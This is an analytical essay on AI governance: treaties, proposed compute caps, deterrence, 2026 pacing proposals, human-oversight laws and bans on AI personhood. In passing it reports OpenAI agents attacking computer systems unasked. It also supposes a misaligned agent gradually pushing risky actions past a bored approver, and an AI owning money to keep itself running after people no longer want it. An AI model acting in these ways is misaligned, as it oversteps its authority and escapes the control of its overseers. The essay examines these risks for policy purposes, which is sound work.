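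The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, has produced the first binding treaty on AI. It adopted its Framework Convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September, when the United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. A state is not bound to carry out the treaty until it ratifies it. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members.

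The convention does little about racing, even among states that ratify it. It requires them to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it leaves out national defense and most research on systems not yet in use. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that it does not specifically address the risk of extinction. According to the convention's explanatory report, the drafters deliberately kept the principles very general.

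Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states have a duty to act even without a new treaty. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing irreversible harm. If courts accepted this, campaigners would have a legal argument against government inaction. But lawyers still dispute what the principle requires, and a general duty to prevent extinction does not specify how much AI training a government should allow. A government could even claim that it was taking precautions by building superintelligence before a reckless rival did.

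The United Nations has mostly created forums for discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue brings governments together, but neither can set or enforce limits on AI, and both cover only non-military AI.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments have also discussed keeping humans in control of nuclear launches. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praises the White House for steps taken around a state visit in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it cannot reveal a secret training run because each side chooses what to report.

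| Agreement | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | Nothing by force of law |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Follow self-written safety limits, voluntarily |
| Council of Europe convention | Keep AI consistent with human rights, once in force and only for states that ratify |
| UN panel and Dialogue, 2025 | Write assessments and hold meetings |
| US–China hotline, 2026 | Share information about incidents; no limit on development |

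In terms of the two-country example, nearly all of these measures are declarations. The convention comes closer to a common standard, but it imposes no trade penalty on countries that don't join and does not cover military competition.

### Designs for a limit

Governments had proposals for international coordination. Miotti and Wasil, who worked for the campaign group Control AI, wrote one for the Bletchley summit. They wanted governments to prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, which they described as about the size of ChatGPT. The only exception would be the Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium, or MAGIC, a secure laboratory with staff from all member countries. MAGIC would study how to control advanced AI, share the benefits of systems it judged safe, and adjust the cap as algorithms improved.

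Miotti and Wasil proposed a "danger threshold" below the cap but gave no figure for it. Companies could train models between the threshold and the cap only if they convinced a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. MAGIC would not regulate smaller models. Governments would also set up a "kill switch", a procedure for halting a training run or withdrawing a model, and practice using it. One suggested drill was to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

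Like Anderljung and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil proposed a compute threshold, but theirs would trigger a ban instead of oversight. The cap is strict. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released the following year, used about 38 times as much compute as the cap allows. The plan also has a serious problem with systems that fall between its thresholds, because Miotti and Wasil admit that experts do not know how to demonstrate that such a system is safe. Until they do, an honest regulator would have to refuse every application, and the danger threshold would become the real cap.

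Miotti and Wasil imagined that one country would impose a national cap first, by executive order if necessary. It would present a treaty at another summit six months after Bletchley, and most major AI powers would sign within a year. Countries that stayed out would face sanctions and restrictions on buying chips. The second summit took place in Seoul about six months later, but it produced voluntary company policies, an approach Miotti and Wasil had called inadequate.

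*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a less drastic approach that works through trade. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify the countries that enforce them, rather than certifying individual companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The proposal is partly modeled on civil aviation, where an international body checks how well each state supervises its airlines.

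A country would have to adopt these trade restrictions to be certified itself. Each state would normally prefer that others bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this rule a state that failed to punish would lose its own access to the market. Domestic regulators would deal with the laboratories, so foreign inspectors would see fewer of their secrets.

Trager and colleagues set no compute threshold in their summary of the plan. They take their definition of frontier AI partly from Anderljung and colleagues and suggest exploring a registry of specialized chips. They also leave out military AI because they expect arms control to take longer. This exclusion makes the plan easier to accept, but a government could avoid the plan by moving its most advanced work into a military program.

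The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China, sets the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and would put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring. The low threshold makes sense because 16 such chips would reach the ceiling in about five years. The draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban would address better algorithms, but inspectors would have to monitor what researchers are working on, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. The institute acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

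These texts provide most of what Hendrycks's appeal lacked by naming who is bound, what triggers the duty and who checks compliance. None of them would fully end competitive pressure, though. Even under MAGIC, companies would compete with models below the cap and could still win customers by making their agents less scrupulous. The cap would offer a different kind of protection by limiting how capable those agents become.

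### Deterrence between rivals

Two years after his appeal for cooperation, Hendrycks published a strategy that relies much less on goodwill. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps with strikes on data centers. This threat should deter states from seeking such a monopoly. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also propose keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and making the United States more competitive, for example by manufacturing more chips domestically.

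Deterrence can change the payoffs, as a treaty can. In the two-country example, successful sabotage might cut the value of cheating from 8 to 2. For this threat to deter cheating, the chance that the rival notices the project in time and the sabotage works must exceed one third. If each has a 50 percent chance, the combined chance is only 25 percent, and cheating is still the better choice. Deterrence therefore requires much the same information as a treaty, but more of it has to come from spying.

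Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would stop a rival's program, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. But they add that a state might take that risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The threat of attack may therefore be least credible early on, when carrying it out would be safest.

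The 2025 strategy keeps part of the 2023 argument. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. But they try to prevent only one especially dangerous move and otherwise accept that states will remain rivals. Their competitiveness program even adds to the pressure that Hendrycks had wanted to remove. He most likely came to think that he had originally asked too much of governments, and his change of emphasis is some evidence that he had.

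### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In 2026, people inside the AI companies increasingly called for coordination. In July, more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This was a more modest request than asking for a particular limit.

Anthropic's chief executive followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but wrote that an extra year or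 two could now greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei conceded that parts of the second are legally difficult without government support. One obstacle is that agreements between rivals to slow down their products are suspect under competition law. Hendrycks's remedy therefore needs governments to allow agreements of a kind they normally try to prevent.

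The White House responded to the growing alarm with another voluntary arrangement. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

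Amodei's November essay instead outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

The most specific part is the speed limit, which would require a company to wait after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. The wait would keep each model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14. The company also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It had just sold shares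 to the public, and the article attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models remain before the critical point. Waiting 14 days for each would add at most 84 days. The wait recommended in the legal proposal would add 360 to 540 days, about the lower half of the year or two that Amodei said would make a large difference. By Amodei's standard, the legal wait might be long enough, but the voluntary one is not. The gap between them illustrates competitive pressure, since Anthropic would lose much less by waiting if its rivals had to wait too.

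Opponents accuse Amodei of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to benefit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, applied the term to the November plan, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The accusation is partly plausible for the proposals on evaluators and audits, because Anthropic has already begun to adopt them and newcomers would have to start paying for them. It does not fit the waiting period well, because a rule triggered by new frontier models would slow the leading companies and let followers catch up.

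Other parts of the outline are also odd choices for a company seeking protection. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal AI law should not shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz supports both points, but he thinks Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence by racing itself, and that the safety practices it hopes they will copy are still far from adequate.

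The plan is weakest in how it deals with China. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement on AI safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports, and he believes the American lead is large enough to allow some caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in 2024 that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China will not attack to prevent its own defeat and that the United States will use its lead to improve safety. Export controls might slow a secret Chinese project, but they also give China's leaders a reason to suspect that American restraint is temporary.

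## Limits on AI autonomy and legal status

Governments can restrict what AI systems may do in use without restricting their development. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended such limits in 2023, writing that humans should keep control of key decisions. This idea has had more success in law than the appeal to end competition, but most of the limits legislators have enacted are narrow, and one of the broadest does not apply yet.

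### What autonomy means

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish this from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that can browse the web, write code and edit documents, but asks before doing anything important, has more agency and less autonomy.

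Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with the agent's help on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
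| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and can only switch the agent off |

Engineers have used such scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these five levels for companies that build their own agents, traces the idea to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. A different scale, one of those collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), combines the range of tasks a system performs with its lack of supervision. It runs from performing a single automated task to performing every task without oversight.

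A legislator could not simply copy the scale into a statute. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, so a level 2 agent might collaborate closely all day without any human taking part. "Involvement" also covers several things that a law would need to separate:

- **Unsupervised time:** how long the system can act before a person looks at what it has done.
- **Scope:** which actions it can take, such as reading email, spending up to $500 or dismissing staff.
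- **Approval:** which of those actions need a person's consent before they take effect.
- **Realistic intervention:** which of them a person could understand and stop in time, given the hours, information and authority that person has.

An autonomy limit is a rule that reserves a decision or action for a human, or requires that a human be able to intervene. Most such rules require a person's approval, because an inspector can easily check whether someone clicked "approve".

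### A thousand approvals an hour

Suppose a manager must approve every decision an AI system makes, and the system makes a thousand an hour. The manager has 3.6 seconds for each. Formally, this is strict control, since nothing happens without a person's consent and the system never acts alone for more than a few seconds. Feng and colleagues would call the manager an approver, at level 4.

If a proper review takes three minutes, however, the manager can review only 20 of the thousand decisions made each hour, or 2 percent. Suppose ten of the thousand are wrong. A manager who picks 20 at random and approves the rest unread will find a wrong one about once every five hours. If a reliable filter instead put half of the wrong decisions among those 20, the manager would find five every hour, even if the other 980 went through without approval. Requiring fewer approvals can therefore give people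 more control, as long as someone other than the system under review decides which cases they see.

Real reviewers have worked faster than this imaginary manager. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors at the American insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. A computer had flagged the requests, and the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said its system sped up payment for routine care.

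People also stop paying attention to machines that usually work. The safety driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had been looking at her phone. American investigators blamed her inattention but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He thought the policies could make matters worse by giving officials an excuse to use faulty software. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

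Feng and colleagues also suggest that a misaligned agent could exploit a bored approver and gradually get riskier actions accepted. But the Cigna result can occur without a scheming agent. An insurer that allows each doctor ten minutes per case will pay much more for reviews than one that allows one second, so the pressure to make approval nominal is the same pressure Hendrycks described.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

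The European Union's AI Act contains the most general oversight duty. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The act classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose, and Annex III lists uses such as hiring and dismissing workers, grading students, assessing creditworthiness, and controlling critical infrastructure. Article 14 would cover the agent in Hendrycks's story when it hires and fires workers, but probably not when it plans a marketing campaign.

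Article 14 is mostly about whether people can realistically intervene. Those in charge of a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The article requires approval only when a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must then each confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

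A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A regulator could argue that an employer who gives a manager 3.6 seconds per decision is not providing that support, but the act sets no minimum time and no maximum caseload. The same problem arose earlier under European data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators have advised that a decision still falls in that category if the human involvement is only a token gesture.

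None of the Article 14 duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but nine days before that date the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed the part of the act that contains Article 14. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III. For high-risk AI systems embedded in products, the date is August 2, 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties begin. That is a reasonable concern about a duty as open as "effective" oversight, but the delay leaves employers free under this act to use systems that no overseer could realistically control for another year.

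### Decisions reserved for a professional

A narrower California law, SB 1120, took effect in January 2025. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2024, the day before he vetoed SB 1047. Under it, an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that care is unnecessary. Insurers may still let software approve care without a person.

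SB 1120 deals with the Cigna problem better than a rule requiring only a professional's approval would, because the professional must also consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. The state's existing health insurance regulators can inspect the tools and penalize insurers, and a willful violation by a health plan is a crime. Since every insurer in the state's regulated market has to pay for the doctor's time, none gains an advantage by leaving the doctor out. Arizona, Maryland and Texas passed similar restrictions in 2025.

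A broader California bill, SB 7, failed. Its supporters called it the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have prohibited employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to check the system's output and gather other relevant information. Employers would also have had to notify workers about a wide range of automated tools. The labor commissioner could have enforced these rules, with a penalty of $500 per violation.

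Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He agreed that some employers might misuse these systems. But he objected that the bill's notice requirements were unfocused and would cover even harmless tools, and that its restrictions on employers were too broad. He also noted that new privacy regulations addressed some of the same concerns. His objections to the notices do not apply to the ban on fully automated dismissal, which a legislature could pass separately.

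### Nuclear launch

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which Congress passed in December 2024, made it American policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of policy guides the armed forces but creates no offense or penalty. Congress never passed a stricter bill that Senator Ed Markey and three House members introduced in April 2023, a month after Hendrycks's paper. That bill would have denied funding for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

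President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is one sentence long and does not provide for inspections. It probably survives because neither side has much to gain by breaking it. A leader who hands the launch decision to AI gives up personal power and risks a war started by a software error.

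Both texts reserve the final decision for humans but restrict AI less in the stages before it. In September 1983, Soviet computers indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He could intervene because he had grounds for doubt that did not come from the computer. A president with a few minutes to decide might comply with the 2024 statement and still have no such grounds if the warnings, damage estimates and list of options all came from AI.

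### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to agree on binding rules in 2026. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, was the obvious place to start. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026), a preview of the meeting, focused on what could form the basis of a future legal instrument. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. *98 States support a legally binding instrument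 on autonomous weapons*, published by a campaign group, put the number of countries supporting a binding agreement at 98 by the middle of the week.

The conference ran past its deadline into the morning of Saturday, November 21. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened over successive drafts. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account of the drafts is specific. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. This became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed.

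States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The rules they suggest could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The half-empty view seems more accurate, because any future text will face the same veto.

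Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China did not join either of those treaties. A treaty without them might still make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the armies whose competition worried Hendrycks.

Even a treaty that required human control would have to define it. Abraham (2024), in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system had marked in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a rule that only required a person to approve each strike would not have changed how they worked.

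The table compares these limits by the five elements of an enforceable rule.

| Limit and status in December 2026 | Who is bound | Trigger | What must be done | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (applies from December 2027) | Providers; users under a related article | A high-risk use | Make effective human oversight possible | National market surveillance authorities | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
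| California SB 1120 (in force) | Health plans and insurers | Denying, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | Have a licensed professional decide | State health insurance regulators | Penalties; a willful breach by a health plan is a crime |
| California SB 7 (vetoed) | Employers | Automated discipline or dismissal | Use a human reviewer; notify workers | Labor commissioner | $500 per violation |
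| US nuclear policy, 2024 (in force) | US armed forces | Carrying out a launch decision | Require positive human action | Congress, through ordinary oversight | No stated penalty |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Two governments, politically | A decision to use nuclear weapons | Keep it under human control | Nobody | Nothing |
| Weapons conference decision, 2026 | States in the talks | None | Work out an instrument by 2028 | The states themselves | Nothing |

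### Laws against AI personhood

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property, make contracts and sue. People and companies have it, but AI systems do not, and Hendrycks wanted to keep it that way for several decades. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have laws against AI personhood, at least one of which predates his 2023 argument. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022.

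Idaho's governor signed the first of these laws, *House Bill 720* (2022), a year before Hendrycks published the selection argument and eight months before ChatGPT's release. It denies personhood to environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, was mostly worried about environmentalists. In East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*, she warned that organizations were seeking rights for natural features to limit access to resources. She also said she did not want children "to be inferior to artificial intelligences".

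Utah's statute *Legal Personhood* (2024) has the clearest wording. It bars any court, legislature or other governmental entity in the state from granting or recognizing legal personhood for 11 categories. AI is first on the list, which also includes bodies of water, astronomical objects and weather. The reasons legislators gave in KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* concern an elephant in a New York zoo, which an advocacy group had tried to free by having a court treat it as a legal person. They also concern a river in Brazil and the "morass of problems" that would follow if such things had a person's rights.

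Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri then copied Utah's list, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Washington bill followed a vote in the city of Everett to give a river legal rights, and the bill's sponsor described it as an answer to a "radical, anti-development agenda". ALEC Exposed's *An Act Regarding Non-Personhood Status for Environmental Elements, Animals and Inanimate Objects* (2022) reproduces a draft bill that was written for legislators to copy and does not mention AI in its title.

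Tennessee's law is the first of the four to be mainly about AI. Its sponsors, Representative Michele Reneau and Senator Mark Pody, explained it in the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Reneau mentioned chatbots as election candidates, companies exploring AI chief executives, and people who had died by suicide after forming attachments to chatbots. Pody wanted to separate machines from "God-created life". The original bill defined "life", but the Senate reduced the bill to one statement, quoted in LegiList's *SB 837*, that "person" in Tennessee law does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine. The bill became law on April 28, 2026.

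Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2. Its sponsor, Representative Cody Maynard, said in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that companies should not be able to "shift off any accidents onto the AI". The bill apparently went no further, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) names a law about schools as one of the state's few AI rules and reports that Maynard hoped to bring back some of his ideas.

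Four states adopted the policy Hendrycks recommended, but mostly for reasons other than his. The sponsors talk about rivers, animals, religion, human dignity and corporate liability, and do not claim that competition will favor selfish AI or that rights would help it spread. There was some concern about advanced AI in Ohio, where the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, testified in favor of the bill, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation*. But when the bill's sponsor was asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered that humans bear God's image.

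The laws also differ from his advice in that he proposed a delay, whereas they have no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing the science. The Regulatory Review suggests making legislators vote again after ten years, which would be closer to his proposal. Utah's law also faces a court challenge from the Nonhuman Rights Project, the group that brought the elephant case. The group argues that the legislature has taken away powers that belong to the courts.

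### Would withholding rights slow selection?

AI systems can spread without legal rights. Companies copy and adopt systems that own nothing, and a ban on AI personhood does not change which ones they find profitable. A ban does prevent an AI from owning money, which it might use to pay for its own computing power and keep running after people had stopped wanting it. Voting rights would be even riskier than property rights, because a company could create millions of voters by copying a file.

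Maynard's concern about liability also supports Hendrycks's aims, though Maynard did not present it that way. If a company could blame a legally separate AI for an accident, harmful systems would be cheaper to use and would presumably spread further.

The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, cited by AI Frontiers, make a serious argument for the other side. They think advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts so that the law has something to take away when they misbehave. Cowen's suggestion that people could control AI agents through contracts depends on a similar right, since a payment cannot influence an agent that cannot keep it. Salib and Goldstein's proposal works only for an AI that wants things and expects to lose them if it breaks the law. Hendrycks sees AIs accumulating their own property as a large part of the danger. It seems safer to keep the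 ban while nobody knows how to test whether an AI responds to legal penalties, and to review it as the evidence improves.

### Companies run by AI agents

No law, including the personhood statutes, yet caps how much of a company or an economy AI agents may run. AI Frontiers points out that the statutes leave open whether AI agents without legal personhood could run a corporation, which is already a legal person. Reneau complained about AI chief executives, but Tennessee's definition does not stop a company from letting software make all of a chief executive's decisions.

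Ordinary company law requires some human involvement. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows only natural persons to serve as directors. But directors can delegate most of the work, and a board that approves an AI's plans four times a year may not understand them well.

Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* comes closest to a limit on AI autonomy. The bill, which has not become law, would void the appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of any company, prevent AI from owning property, and require owners to supervise systems that could affect people's welfare or safety. It restricts AI's formal titles more than its power, so a company could still have a nominal human chief executive, like the one in Hendrycks's TIME article, as long as someone supervised the AI assistant making the decisions.

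Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), of the AI company Hugging Face, propose a more general limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. A ban on fully autonomous agents would rule out the top of the scale but barely address level 4, where most problems with nominal approval occur.

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body with evidence that it stays at or below that level. The body would test it privately, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new setting. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first let it attempt tasks alone, then gradually add human help until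 it succeeded often enough. This measures how much help an agent needs, which differs somewhat from how much control a person keeps. Feng and colleagues also do not say who must obtain a certificate or what happens to a developer that operates without one, so the proposal lacks two of the five elements, though a legislature could add them.

Each certificate would still cover only one agent, so a company could replace its whole staff with agents certified at level 3, each consulting another agent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) addresses the combined effect of AI systems, arguing that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. Its suggestions include measuring the share of economic activity that AI controls, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets,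 and taxing revenue that AI generates. These proposals best fit the selection argument, but they are suggestions for research and policy, not draft laws.

A legislator who wanted a cap would first have to choose what to count. Suppose an AI agent places a thousand small orders a day for a company while its managers make ten large investments. AI makes 99 percent of the decisions, but if each order is worth $100 and each investment $90,000, it controls only 10 percent of the money. A cap based on decisions would encourage the company to combine its orders, and a cap based on money would not cover an agent that dismisses workers or sets prices. Either cap would also encourage companies to move the automated work to a contractor or to another country. A tax would have some of these problems too, but an error in measuring AI's share would change how much tax the company owed, whereas under a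 cap the same error could stop it from operating.

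## Whether model rules weaken competitive selection

Few autonomy limits are in force, so for now any legal protection against selfish AI must come mostly from the model rules in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. Their drafters were not trying to answer Hendrycks, but the rules could still weaken the selection he described if they reduce what developers lose by being careful or increase what they lose by being careless.

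### What a common duty can do

Suppose a thorough round of safety testing costs a developer $20 million, including the sales it loses while it waits. If only one developer tests, it falls $20 million behind its rivals. If a law makes every developer test, they all pay that cost and careless developers no longer gain by skipping it, so the covariance in the Price equation shrinks toward zero.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that SB 53 mostly codifies what the large companies already claimed to do, and so levels the playing field. It estimates that the law applies to five to eight companies. With so few competitors, a shared legal duty can cover most American frontier developers at once.

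SB 53 puts competitors on equal terms only for what it requires, which is a published framework rather than a certain amount of testing. One company could describe $20 million worth of testing and another $1 million worth, and both would comply, but the more careful company would still have spent $19 million more.

Publication may narrow that gap, because buyers and rivals can see which companies take fewer precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also compares twelve companies' policies. A bank choosing a supplier could consult either. Brookings expects risk assessments to become a normal part of procurement and fundraising, which would reward careful companies even where the law does not.

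Whether model rules weaken competitive selection depends on what companies disclose and what buyers want. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, and the state keeps confidential their summaries of the risks from using models internally. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the reports could become a formality. A buyer who wants a ruthless agent can also use the published frameworks to find the least careful supplier.

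### When breaking a rule pays

A company that cares only about money will break a rule when:

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Under SB 53 the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. If a company gains $20 million by skipping a test it promised in its framework and releasing its model sooner, and has a 50% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is at most 0.5 × $1 million = $500,000. It comes out at least $19.5 million ahead on average, and would still gain at least $19 million if it were certain to be caught. The assumed gain is reasonable, since a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day.

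According to an analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), lawmakers had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Without audits, the state will probably detect fewer violations. The $10 million fine would not have deterred this company either, as the table shows using assumed revenue of $10 billion and an exchange rate of one dollar per euro.

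| Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at a one-half chance | Chance of detection that would cancel a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | $0.5 million | None is high enough |
| New York, repeat violation: $3 million | $1.5 million | None is high enough |
| Earlier version of SB 53: $10 million | $5 million | None is high enough |
| EU AI Act: 3% of turnover, $300 million | $150 million | About 7% |

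The calculation also assumes that the company commits one violation, keeps its gain, and faces no consequences besides the fine. If California could prove forty separate violations and obtain the maximum fine for each, the expected penalty would equal the gain.

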